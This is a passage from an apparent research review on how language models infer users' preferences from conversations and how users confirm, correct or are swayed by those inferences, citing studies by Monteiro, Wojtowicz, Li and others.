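People find mistakes worth correcting in what models infer about them from ordinary use. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their conversations. The users judged 77.2% of 215 inferences accurate. The researchers' tool had picked about half of the 215 for being especially sensitive.

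When the system inferred a habit from a single request, one participant objected, "I only asked you one time." With that sentence, she corrected the kind of scope error that C3PO and TellOnce try to prevent. Another participant had pasted in a job description, and the system mistook a detail in it for a fact about them.

Fifteen of the inferences were accurate but made people uncomfortable. Some participants were willing to keep such an inference but wanted to limit who could use it. Buttons for confirming, removing or changing a statement don't let them do this. If a user deletes a true statement because she doesn't want anyone to use it, a system that counts the deletion as zero will learn something false about her preferences.

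### Does the guess influence the answer?

Showing people a guess may also change what they say. A user who reads "You love emotional depth" might agree because it is flattering or because that level is already selected. Wojtowicz and colleagues had no group that rated the dimensions without a suggested level, so their experiments can't rule this out. For films, people endorsed profiles built from affirmed statements, even though those statements didn't help predict their choices. This could be because the suggestions influenced their answers, or because the statements only repeated what the choices already revealed.

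Li and colleagues looked for such an effect in GATE. They compared people questioned by GPT-4 with people who had only written a paragraph, and similar shares of each group answered yes to each test question. Being questioned therefore didn't seem to push people in one direction. But an open question is less suggestive than a stated guess, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in group averages. Li and colleagues also warn that users may trust a model's predictions too much.

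People can also be wrong about themselves without any prompting. Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) said urgency was the main factor in whether they wanted help from AI, but it didn't predict their preferences. The researchers suggest this is because urgent emails are easier to remember and urgency sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort.

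An assistant that treated a user's mistaken statement as final would repeat the mistake. In the objective that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, enough of a person's choices can outweigh what they have said. The researchers set $\mu$, the weight on people's feedback, to 2 during the dilemma experiment. When they later tuned it for accuracy, the best value was nearly always between 0.01 and 1.
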